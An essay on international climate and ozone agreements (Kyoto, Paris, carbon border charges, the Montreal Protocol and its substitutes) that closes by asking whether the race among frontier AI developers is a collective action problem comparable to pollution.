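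The EU set up a market in emission permits for its power stations and factories, largely to meet its Kyoto target, and the market outlasted Kyoto. *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) estimates that the market prevented more than a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 percent of the EU's total.

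### Pledges in place of limits

The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country decide how much to contribute. Almost every country agreed to the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. Every five years, each government submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, which the agreement says should go further than the last. Countries must report on their progress, and every five years they jointly review how far the world is from the goal. They are legally required to submit pledges but not to achieve them, and the compliance committee can't punish anyone.

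The Paris Agreement solved the participation problem that had defeated Kyoto by letting countries set their own targets. China and India could join without accepting limits set by others. Because the American target was not legally binding, President Barack Obama could join without asking the Senate. But the agreement did not close the gap between what countries do in their own interest and what would be best for all of them. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on pledge and review had suggested that reviews would raise pledges more reliably than they would raise contributions.

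The first worldwide review, which ended in Dubai in 2023, found that the pledges were inadequate. Broeders and Mongelli report in *The Paris Agreement ten years later* that governments responded by calling for a transition away from fossil fuels and a tripling of the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. The paper attributes slow progress partly to domestic politics, since the costs of climate policy are often immediate and fall on particular groups, while the benefits arrive later and are spread widely.

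### How large is the gap?

Each year UNEP compares countries' pledges with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. The summary of its October 2026 report, reprinted by the blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts world emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. UNEP now considers it impossible to limit warming to 1.5 °C without first passing 1.6 °C. On the lowest path still available, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. That path would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere over the century, which may not be feasible.

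| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest pledges, if countries meet them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2 °C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed for the lowest path back to 1.5 °C | 18% | 45% |

All these cuts are relative to 2025. Even if countries met all their pledges, including those conditional on outside help, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2 °C path and 16 billion above the 1.5 °C path.

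The same report projects warming of 2.6 °C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8 °C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives similar figures: 2.6 °C if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets and 2.7 °C under current policies. It projects 1.9 °C if governments also keep all their long-term promises, such as reaching net zero emissions by mid-century. Most of the improvement in that scenario depends on promises that come due after today's politicians have left office.

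If governments set their own targets, high compliance is weak evidence that a treaty is working. When the UNEP report appeared, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj pointed out that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver (Rogelj 2026). Victor found the same pattern in the 1985 sulphur treaty.

### The United States leaves again

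The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump gave formal notice. It had also left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021, which makes it the only country to have quit twice, as Schonhardt (2026) notes in *So long, Paris*. The United States had joined quickly, without Senate approval, and it was also able to leave quickly.

Earlier that month, the Trump administration had also announced that it was leaving the Framework Convention itself and the UN's panel of climate scientists. They were among 66 organizations it planned to leave, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). The UN notification *United States of America* (2026) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 27 February 2026, so the United States will remain a party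 to the convention until 27 February 2027. No other country has ever announced that it wants to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

This second exit may be harder to reverse. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026), so a future president would have to rejoin both. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would require a new vote.

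The effect of the American withdrawal from Paris on projected warming is easier to estimate. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) puts it at about 0.1 °C, and Climate Action Tracker calculated that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07 °C. UNEP's projection for countries' pledges rose from 2.3–2.5 °C in 2025 to 2.6 °C in 2026, and AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) attributes much of the increase to the United States. The withdrawal could explain most of the increase if measured from 2.5 °C, but only about a third if measured from 2.3 °C. These estimates leave out any effect on other governments, which may do less if they see a large country free riding without consequences.

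So far no other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argues in *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* that the annual climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026 produced few meaningful commitments.

### How much credit does Paris deserve?

Defenders of the agreement point out that the outlook has improved. When governments adopted it, projections put warming at 3 to 3.5 °C by the end of the century, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. World emissions grew 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 but only 0.8 percent a year from 2016 to 2025. Solar and wind power have spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts. UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in these changes, according to Balkan Green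 Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

The Paris Agreement may have helped by setting regular deadlines, which put pressure on governments to announce something. More than 140 countries have net zero targets. Such targets may persuade companies that demand for clean technology will last, which makes it safer to build factories. As production grows, costs fall, and once an emissions cut costs a country less than the country itself gains from it, the country will make the cut with or without a treaty.

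But the technology was improving well before 2015. Solar panel prices fell about 80 percent between the end of 2009 and the end of 2015, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese manufacturing. Since nearly every country joined Paris at about the same time, researchers can't compare members with similar outsiders, as they did for Kyoto. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but that doesn't show how many of those policies governments would have adopted without Paris.

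Some of the apparent progress also comes from changes in how analysts make projections. UNEP acknowledged in 2025 that changes in its methods accounted for part of that year's improvement. Climate Action Tracker, whose projection for current policies has barely moved since 2021, describes the period as five years of stalled action. The Paris Agreement probably encouraged some policies and investment, especially in its first years, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the fall in projected warming.

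### A climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a way to add enforcement to climate agreements. Members of a club would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could impose through a tax or a permit market. They would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff would not depend on a product's carbon content, because its purpose would be to make staying out expensive.

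Nordhaus tested this in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, the only stable outcomes reduced emissions very little. At carbon prices of $25 or less, nearly every region took part when the tariff was a few percent. At $50, getting that many regions to take part required a higher tariff, and at $100 few took part even with a tariff of 10 percent.

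A rough calculation shows why high carbon prices are much harder to sustain. Suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes a year, and each $25 added to the carbon price cuts that by another 50 million. At $25, the cuts cost between nothing and $25 a tonne, or $12.50 on average, for a total of $625 million. At $100, the country cuts 200 million tonnes at an average of $50, for a total of $10 billion. Quadrupling the price therefore makes the total cost 16 times as high. If the country exports $100 billion of goods to the club, a 3 percent tariff costs it up to $3 billion, which is easily enough to make it accept the lower carbon price but far too little to make it accept the higher one.

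The tariff in Nordhaus's model is credible because large importers gain from it. Foreign exporters lower their prices to keep their customers, so the club's members collect revenue partly at outsiders' expense. But outsiders could impose tariffs on the club in return. Nordhaus assumed that new trade rules would forbid such retaliation, but Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep that kind of promise. His results therefore show how well a club could work if outsiders did not retaliate.

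The Group of Seven rich democracies launched the Climate Club in December 2022. Its dozens of members discuss standards for clean steel and cement, but the club has no penalty tariff.

### The EU's border charge

The nearest real test is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. European factories pay for permits to emit carbon dioxide, so governments worried about leakage. Until now the EU has mostly dealt with this by giving exposed industries free permits, which it plans to phase out by 2034. As it does, importers will have to pay for the carbon released in making the goods they import. The charge covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Importers began reporting emissions in October 2023, and the charge applies to goods imported since January 2026.

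Suppose making a tonne of imported steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, permits cost €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the EU's standard for an efficient producer is 1.4 tonnes. In 2026 European producers still receive free permits for 97.5 percent of that standard, or 1.365 tonnes. The importer therefore owes for the remaining 0.635 tonnes, or about €48. By 2034 the free permits will be gone and the importer will owe the full €150. If the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, the importer can deduct it.

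That deduction gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves, because otherwise the money goes to Europe. Several have moved in this direction. Türkiye, which sells more to the EU than to anyone else, passed a law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in the same year, and Britain plans a border charge for January 2027. The timing suggests that the EU's charge had some influence, most clearly in Türkiye, but these governments also had domestic plans. China had intended for years to bring heavy industry into its market.

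Effects on trade will take longer to measure. Under EU rules adopted in 2025, importers can't buy the certificates they need for their 2026 imports until February 2027. The rules also exempt anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes a year of most covered goods. This spares about 90 percent of importers the paperwork, while about 99 percent of the emissions remain covered.

The charge is far weaker than Nordhaus's tariff. For a country that sells the EU €50 billion of goods a year, including €2 billion of steel and aluminium, a uniform 3 percent tariff would cost up to €1.5 billion, while a carbon charge worth 10 percent of the metal's value would come to €200 million. Exporters may also be able to avoid much of the charge by sending the EU the output of their cleanest plants and selling the rest elsewhere. China makes about a billion tonnes of steel a year and ships well under 1 percent of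 it to the EU, so it could supply the EU with cleaner steel without changing how it makes the rest.

Barrett foresaw these limits in 2008. He argued that a border tax can reduce leakage but leaves the free-rider problem in place, since a country can still refuse to cut emissions from everything it doesn't export. The tax is also hard to administer. Making two identical steel beams in the same country may have produced very different emissions, depending on how each plant got its electricity, and an inspector can't tell by looking at the beams. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up their planned ban on products made with CFCs for the same reason. The EU relies on reports from producers and outside verifiers, and uses default values for producers who don't supply their own figures.

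Unlike a pure punishment, the charge protects European factories from competitors who don't pay for their emissions. This gives the EU its own reason to keep it, much as members of the Montreal Protocol had a reason to block imports from outsiders. But Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and India and China have called the charge unfair protectionism. In a joint statement with the United States that August, the EU promised to work on making the rules more flexible. If large trading partners can win exemptions, smaller ones will have less reason to adopt a carbon price.

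Poorer countries also object that they did little to cause the warming. The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD (2021), modelled an early design of a similar charge in *A European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism: Implications for developing countries*. At a carbon price of $44 a tonne, the charge would reduce leakage from 13.3 percent of the EU's cuts to 5.2 percent, but lower world emissions by only about 0.1 percent. Incomes would rise by $2.5 billion in developed countries and fall by $5.9 billion in developing ones, though the final rules differ from the design modelled. The EU could offset the losses by giving the revenue to the countries that bear them, as the Multilateral Fund did for ozone, but the European Commission has proposed putting most of it into the EU's own budget.

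## Was ozone an easier problem, or did it have a better treaty?

The Montreal Protocol achieved far more than the climate treaties, but that may be because ozone was an easier problem. One commenter, replying online to Dlal's post about the protocol's anniversary, called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because it involved few factories, a concentrated industry and simple substitutes. If so, the protocol's trade ban, fund and adjustable limits may have mattered little, and copying them would do little for a harder problem.

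### What the United States stood to gain

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States largely decided the fate of both treaties by weighing its own costs and benefits. His ozone estimates were made by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the late 1980s, and his climate estimates were published by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer in 2000. The table gives the American figures in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for ozone and 1990 prices for climate.

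| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

By these estimates, if the United States had cut CFCs by itself, it would have gained 65 times what it spent. In the 100-country example, a cut costs each country 5 and brings it only 2, so no country acts alone. At the United States' ratio for CFCs, a cut that cost 5 would have brought it more than 300. Under Kyoto, it would have lost money even if every other party had complied. The zero in the last row is Sunstein's rough assumption, but a small positive number would not change the result.

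The EPA's forecasts show why the United States wanted a treaty even though it stood to gain so much by acting alone.

| Expected loss of ozone | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| Cuts by the United States alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

American cuts alone would have helped for a few decades, until growing CFC use elsewhere cancelled them out. Sunstein adds that other governments had weaker reasons to act. The Europeans wanted only a freeze, and developing countries wanted payment. Skin cancer, the harm that most alarmed Americans, mainly threatens people with light skin.

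The EPA's total is uncertain. Sunstein also gives an estimate, adapted from a 1997 Canadian study, that puts the benefits to all countries up to 2060 at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of what the EPA expected for just the United States. The EPA counted deaths as far ahead as 2165 and discounted future benefits relatively little, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, the United States would have gained by acting alone even if the EPA had overstated the benefits sixtyfold.

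The Kyoto figures are harder to interpret because they partly measure the treaty's design. Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100, in part because it did not limit emissions from developing countries. They estimated that it would cost the United States $325 billion if industrial countries could trade allowances with one another, $852 billion without effective trading, and $91 billion if the whole world took part. A treaty with more members would therefore have offered the United States larger benefits at a lower cost. Likewise, about $2.2 trillion of Montreal's benefits to Americans depended on cuts by other countries, which the treaty had to secure. Sunstein's comparison shows why the United States liked Montreal and disliked Kyoto, but it cannot show how much of the difference came from the treaties and how much from the problems they addressed.

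### Did these figures drive the decisions?

There is good evidence that economic analysis influenced US policy on ozone. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, concludes that economic arguments played a significant role in the administration's decision to lead the international effort. Reagan's budget office doubted that strict controls were worthwhile, but the EPA favoured them. According to a participant quoted by Sunstein, a study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the dispute. It found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost.

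Luck also played a part. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) draws on the memoir of Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, who thought the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. Reagan unexpectedly overruled members of his administration to approve the agreement. He had twice had skin cancers removed, which some people think influenced him. Britain also gave up the presidency of the European Community at a helpful moment, and countries that favoured controls took over the negotiations.

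In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), Magraw disputes Sunstein's account of the climate case. He worked in the US government from 1992 to 2001 and says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis did much to shape its policy on Kyoto. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, the Bush administration's dislike of international law and its ties to the oil industry, and a Senate that had become reluctant to approve environmental treaties. The Senate had not approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea either, although Presidents Clinton and Bush, the security establishment, industry and environmental groups all supported it. It might also have failed to approve a climate treaty with a much better balance of costs and benefits.

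Magraw's explanation fits the years after 2001 better than it fits the Senate's unanimous resolution of 1997, in which senators objected to the treaty's cost and to the lack of limits on developing countries. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little, not that they read technical studies, and the resolution supports that claim.

Magraw also thinks the climate figures are too speculative to use. Many more activities cause climate change than cause ozone depletion, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a sudden disaster such as a shutdown of the Gulf Stream. He points out that developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed they would cut their own emissions. Part of Kyoto's value therefore lay in the later treaties it might have made possible. Sunstein mentions this value but leaves it out of his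 totals.

Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), accept that governments care about domestic costs and benefits, but they doubt Sunstein's proposed remedy, which is to bring China into a worldwide market for emission permits. If China received enough permits to cover its expected growth, it could cut emissions and sell the permits it no longer needed. That would make the treaty more attractive to China, but countries like the United States would get fewer permits and bear the cost.

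They also reproduce estimates of what 2.5 °C of warming would cost the largest emitters each year. India would lose 4.93 percent of its GDP and Europe 2.83 percent. The United States would lose only 0.45 percent and China 0.22 percent, and Russia would gain 0.65 percent. If governments believed these estimates, even a perfect climate treaty would have offered little to the United States and China, the two countries whose cuts mattered most. Orszag and Dinan think the estimates understate the danger because they treat a small chance of enormous losses as a modest, certain loss. A government that saw emission cuts as insurance against catastrophe might pay much more for them.

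Sunstein's theory fits European governments less neatly than it fits the American one. As he would expect, Britain resisted limits on CFCs while Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers, was exporting them. He argues that Britain and Germany accepted Kyoto because it required little of them. By 1997 British emissions were already 5 percent below the 1990 level, and German emissions were 10 percent below it because East German industry had collapsed. But the targets both countries accepted within the EU required further cuts. Sunstein also thought it highly likely that most EU members would miss their targets, which turned out to be wrong.

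### The case for better design

Barrett accepts that the two problems were very different and calls the starting conditions for ozone "unusually favourable". Ozone depletion harms every country, whereas gradual warming would help some. The damage from CFCs was large compared with the cost of replacing them, and the companies that made them were best placed to make the replacements. But he argues that the treaty also made a huge difference, and that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

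He points to five features of the Montreal Protocol. It limited consumption as well as production, set limits for developing countries, made its cuts permanent, paid poorer countries' costs and restricted trade with outsiders. Kyoto matched it on none of these. The parties adjusted or amended the Montreal Protocol seven times in the eleven years after the Montreal meeting, about as long as it took after the Kyoto meeting for that treaty's first limits to take effect. This contrast proves little on its own, since governments can also move faster on an easier problem.

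Better evidence comes from countries that lacked the favourable starting conditions. China and India had small CFC industries that they expected to grow, and joined only after the parties created the Multilateral Fund. American enthusiasm cannot explain their decision, and the EPA's forecasts implied that ozone depletion would have continued in the long run without them.

HFCs allow a closer comparison, because both treaties have covered them. Under Kyoto, world consumption kept growing quickly. Governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2016, and consumption peaked seven years later. Alternatives had improved in the meantime, so the change of treaty does not explain the whole difference, but the chemicals cannot explain it, because they were the same under both treaties.

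### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

Barrett's earlier theory, by contrast, predicts that a treaty with very many members will require little beyond what they would have done anyway, and his 1994 paper treated Montreal as an example. Sandler and Murdoch likewise suggested in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994) that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

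*The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) tested whether self-interest could explain the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions that countries made in the late 1980s, before the treaty required them. If each country cut only as much as suited it, richer countries should have cut more, just as richer people buy more of most things. Cuts did rise almost in proportion to national income, after allowing for differences such as political and civil freedom. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the early cuts were consistent with self-interest.

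Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the record. The estimation method seems to have created the link between income and cuts, which did not hold when Wagner used the figures that countries had reported to UNEP. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time had only the older data to respond to, and that stockpiling might have distorted the UNEP figures. Stockpiling is a fair concern, but a finding that holds in only one of two datasets is weak evidence that the treaty was symbolic.

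Even if the finding were well established, it would cover only the first few years. Sunstein acknowledges that governments may also have made those early cuts because they expected a treaty.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, studied CFC production in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988. They found that production rose with income up to about $16,000 per person, at 1986 prices, and fell above that level. Projecting this pattern forward, they estimated that without the treaty, world CFC production would have tripled over the next 50 years, with much of the growth in developing countries.

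This estimate assumes that governments would have kept behaving as they did before 1988, the year scientists established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. Some countries would surely have responded to that news, so tripling is probably too high. But the study helps explain how early cuts could be self-interested while the treaty as a whole was not. Rich countries were reaching the point where they wanted to cut CFCs for their own sake, but most of the world's people lived in countries that were far from that point.

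Other researchers have studied why countries joined. If governments were free riding, each new member would make the others less eager to ratify. *Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) tested whether countries' decisions depended on one another and rejected free riding as an explanation. According to Dugoua, Wagner (2016) argued that the trade measures promoted full participation. Both results fit a treaty that becomes more attractive to join as membership grows. But they concern ratification, and a country can ratify a treaty that changes little about what it does.

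### Were substitutes ready before the treaty?

According to many accounts of the Montreal Protocol, industry already had replacements for CFCs and so had no reason to fight the treaty. In 2002, for instance, the *New York Times* attributed much of the treaty's success to substitutes that were "readily available".

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs and made about half of those sold in the United States. In the 1970s one of its executives told a Senate panel that the theory linking CFCs to ozone loss was "purely speculative". DuPont and other companies began looking for alternatives late in that decade but stopped around 1981. According to Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), which Dugoua and Sunstein both use, the companies expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Nobody would buy them without regulation, which the new Reagan administration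 opposed.

In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported an international freeze on CFCs, and it later promised to stop making them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests under the threat of domestic regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and the company had identified alternatives that could earn more. It could also take the risk because CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. But DuPont warned that the agreement had to include as many countries as possible, or production would move abroad. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes. The British company ICI later saw a chance to sell substitutes too, and Britain dropped its opposition.

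Some alternatives to CFCs were ready to use in 1986, but others still needed work. Chemists knew that the best replacements would be similar in structure to CFCs, and had known of many HCFCs and HFCs for decades. One of these chemicals, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production, but its toxicity limited its uses. Companies could also cheaply cut their use of CFCs by recycling them or reducing waste. But for refrigerators and air conditioners, they still had to find ways to make new chemicals affordably, test whether they were safe, and redesign equipment to use them.

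Dugoua tested whether this work came before or after the treaty. She searched American patents and scientific articles for 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. For comparison, she used 28 industrial chemicals with similar uses and earlier trends but no connection to ozone. Before the treaty, each substitute appeared in an average of 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, that number rose by about 21 more than for the comparison chemicals, an increase of almost 400 percent.

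That figure overstates the number of new inventions, because 40 percent of the patents mention more than one substitute and so are counted more than once. When Dugoua counted each patent once and used another method of comparison, she found 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135 percent. Articles increased by about 177 percent.

She also checked whether companies had already invented substitutes in secret. If they had, they would have rushed to patent them before their rivals did once governments had signed the treaty. Monthly figures instead show that the number of patents grew gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. DuPont and another American company, Allied, applied within weeks of the signing for some patents that other inventors later cited often, so they probably had a head start. But most of their patents came after 1989, and 87 percent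 of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never patented one before.

The evidence that the treaty itself caused the increase is less conclusive. Just six months after the Montreal meeting, scientists discovered that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. This could have persuaded companies that their own governments would soon restrict CFCs, with or without a treaty. Dugoua's method cannot separate that expectation from the effects of the agreement, its later amendments and the national laws that implemented them. Consumer pressure is an unlikely explanation, because she shows that patents also increased for substitutes that consumers never encountered.

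When governments met in Montreal in 1987, known methods could achieve the halving of CFC use they agreed to, at least for uses such as aerosols and some foams, but not yet the complete phase-out they agreed to three years later. Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) therefore goes a little too far when it calls the idea that substitutes were ready "almost entirely wrong" and credits the threat of deep cuts with producing them.

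Dugoua argues that the first step made the second one possible. Suppose that in the 100-country example, an easy cut costs a country 1 unit, a hard cut costs it 5, and each cut again brings every country 2. Countries will make the easy cut for their own sake but refuse the hard one. If companies then find a way to make the hard cut for 1.5, countries will want to make that one too. Barrett's theory leaves out this possibility because it assumes that costs are fixed. But companies will only do the research if they expect the market for the new products to be large enough to repay it. A treaty that covered most of the world's CFC market gave them much more reason to expect that.

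### What the treaties found and what they changed

Some differences between ozone and climate come from chemistry and geography, which no negotiator could have changed. Others come at least partly from government choices. The cost estimates in the table are from Sunstein and use different base years.

| | Ozone | Climate | Origin of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Power plants, vehicles, factories and farms everywhere | Found |
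| Cost of stopping | $235 billion worldwide for the Montreal Protocol | $217–338 billion worldwide for Kyoto's small cuts alone | Mostly found |
| Substitutes | Known to chemists, but few ready for use | Still lacking for many uses in 1997 | Partly made |
| Who is harmed, and when | All countries, within decades | Some countries far more than others, over centuries | Found |
| Visibility of damage | Ozone hole and skin cancer | Gradual and hard to tell from ordinary weather | Found |
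| Monitoring | Production and trade of a few chemicals | Emissions from countless sources | Partly made |
| Industry interests | CFC makers could sell the replacements | Most fossil fuel companies expected to lose | Partly made |

The cost estimates show how much harder the climate problem was. The two treaties would have cost the world similar amounts, but Montreal would have removed most of the threat to the ozone layer, while Kyoto would have reduced warming by a barely noticeable amount. Legal Planet notes that fossil fuels still supply 80 percent of the world's energy, whereas people could give up CFC spray cans with little trouble. No trade ban or fund would have made cutting greenhouse gas emissions as cheap as phasing out CFCs.

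How easily each treaty could be monitored depended more on its design. Like greenhouse gases, CFCs escape from countless sources, but Montreal limited production and trade instead of emissions. Kyoto limited net emissions, so its accounting had to include forests, farms and disputed credits. Legal Planet suggests limiting the production and use of fossil fuels, which governments can count more easily than emissions. That would still leave out methane from farming and carbon dioxide from clearing forests.

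Industry's interests changed most during the ozone negotiations. CFC makers already had the skills to make substitutes, which was a lucky feature of the problem. But skill alone was not enough, since they had the same skills in 1981, when they abandoned their research. Expected regulation created demand for substitutes, and the treaty extended that demand to most of the world. Favourable conditions explain why the United States was willing to start without waiting for everyone else, but they do much less to explain why China and India joined, or why companies invested enough to make a complete phase-out possible.

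The climate treaties never gave oil and coal companies a comparable reason to change sides. Solar panel makers now profit from cutting emissions, but most of them were never in the fossil fuel business. Their success gives governments a cheaper alternative to fossil fuels, but oil and coal companies still have just as much to lose.

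## Is the race among AI developers the same kind of problem?

Some people in the AI industry think so. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) interviewed one of them, Jack Clark, in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*. But that term can refer to two different problems. One is the race among a few frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable models. The other is the spread of AI through society, as a great many firms, users and governments adopt it and each hands over a little more work or control. The spread is much more like pollution than the race, which has more in common with a nuclear standoff.

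*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also separates racing from harms that many actors cause together. It treats racing as something that makes every kind of AI risk worse, and puts unintended harms for which many actors share responsibility in their own category.

### One developer could be enough

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the first atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it wouldn't. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1 percent chance of ending all life, and that ten more years of study could have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait but feared that Hitler wouldn't, so they might have tested the bomb anyway.

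Although nobody in this story wants a catastrophe, Bostrom counts the case as a Type-2a vulnerability, his category for dangers from single powerful actors, because the project would have imposed a risk on everyone else. A race to build AI fits this description. The developer that moves fastest keeps the profit or the military advantage, but if it loses control of a dangerous model, everyone may suffer.

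Suppose a developer with 10,000 employees, by racing, adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people. The expected toll is 80 million deaths, including 100 among its own staff. The staff therefore bear about 1/800,000 of the expected harm, compared with the 1 percent borne by a country that refuses to make cuts in the 100-country example.

If 99 of the 100 countries cut their emissions, they prevent 99 percent of the damage, whereas a single frontier developer could still cause the disaster even if the other four slow down.

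People can take a great risk without being pushed into it by competition. Bostrom has a separate category, Type-0, for disasters that would happen even if everyone coordinated, because they would all judge the risk worth taking. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether each developer would slow down if it were sure the others would too. If not, the developers don't think the danger justifies the delay, and a treaty that stops free riding won't change their minds.

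Some developers suggest they would slow down if their rivals did too. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow down. We would expect such statements in a collective action problem, but they are weak evidence, because a company that thinks its rivals will keep going can offer to slow down with them without expecting to have to do it.

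Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a severe coordination failure in which racing is each developer's best choice whatever the others do, as refusing to cut is for each country in the 100-country example. This is doubtful, because a developer that expected its rivals to slow down might prefer to slow down too, rather than endanger itself for a prize it could pursue more safely. Bank runs, one of Dasdan's examples, work this way. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank does best to do the same. If AI development is similar, developers need assurance about one another more than they need punishment. Dasdan also calculates that governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than dealing with climate change or nuclear weapons, but a single score can't show which differences make AI harder to govern and which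 make it easier.

### How racing differs from emitting

| | Emitting | Racing | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's gain | Does little direct harm | Threatens a developer's business or a state's security | Mostly harder |
| Harm to the actor itself | Tiny for most emitters | As bad as for anyone else | Easier |
| Danger threshold | Uncertain, but scientists can measure the gases | Unknown, and there may not be one | Harder |
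| Number of actors | Every country and billions of people | A few companies and states | Mostly easier |
| Time available | Decades | Perhaps years | Mostly harder |

A country that burns more coal harms its neighbours mainly through the extra warming, whereas a developer that builds a better model may take its rivals' customers and make a foreign government fear for its security. Slowing down while rivals continue is therefore risky, and so is trusting a rival that might cheat.

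Because much of the prize in a race comes from being ahead, developers lose less by slowing down together than by slowing down alone. If two developers both halve their speed, the leader still finishes first. In the 100-country example, by contrast, a cut costs each country 5 however many others make one. But the developer that is behind may not want to preserve the order. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to cement American dominance. The plan was an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control.

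Developers have a selfish reason for caution that most polluters lack. Each of the 10,000 employees in the example faces an extra 1 percent chance of dying, which is a lot to accept for a larger bonus. This reason is weaker if they think a rival would take the same risk in their place, because slowing down would then barely reduce their danger. It also has no effect on people who believe their own company is the careful one.

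Uncertainty about the threshold, which undermined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, may be a greater obstacle. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide and estimate how much warming a given amount will cause, but nobody has a comparable scale for AI. It is unclear how capable a model must be before its developer could lose control of it, or whether the danger rises gradually, so each developer can believe that its next model is still safe.

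A visible warning could help, as the ozone hole did with CFCs. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis might lead governments to coordinate on AI. But they can coordinate afterward only if people survive the crisis with enough control left to act, and the first serious failure might be large.

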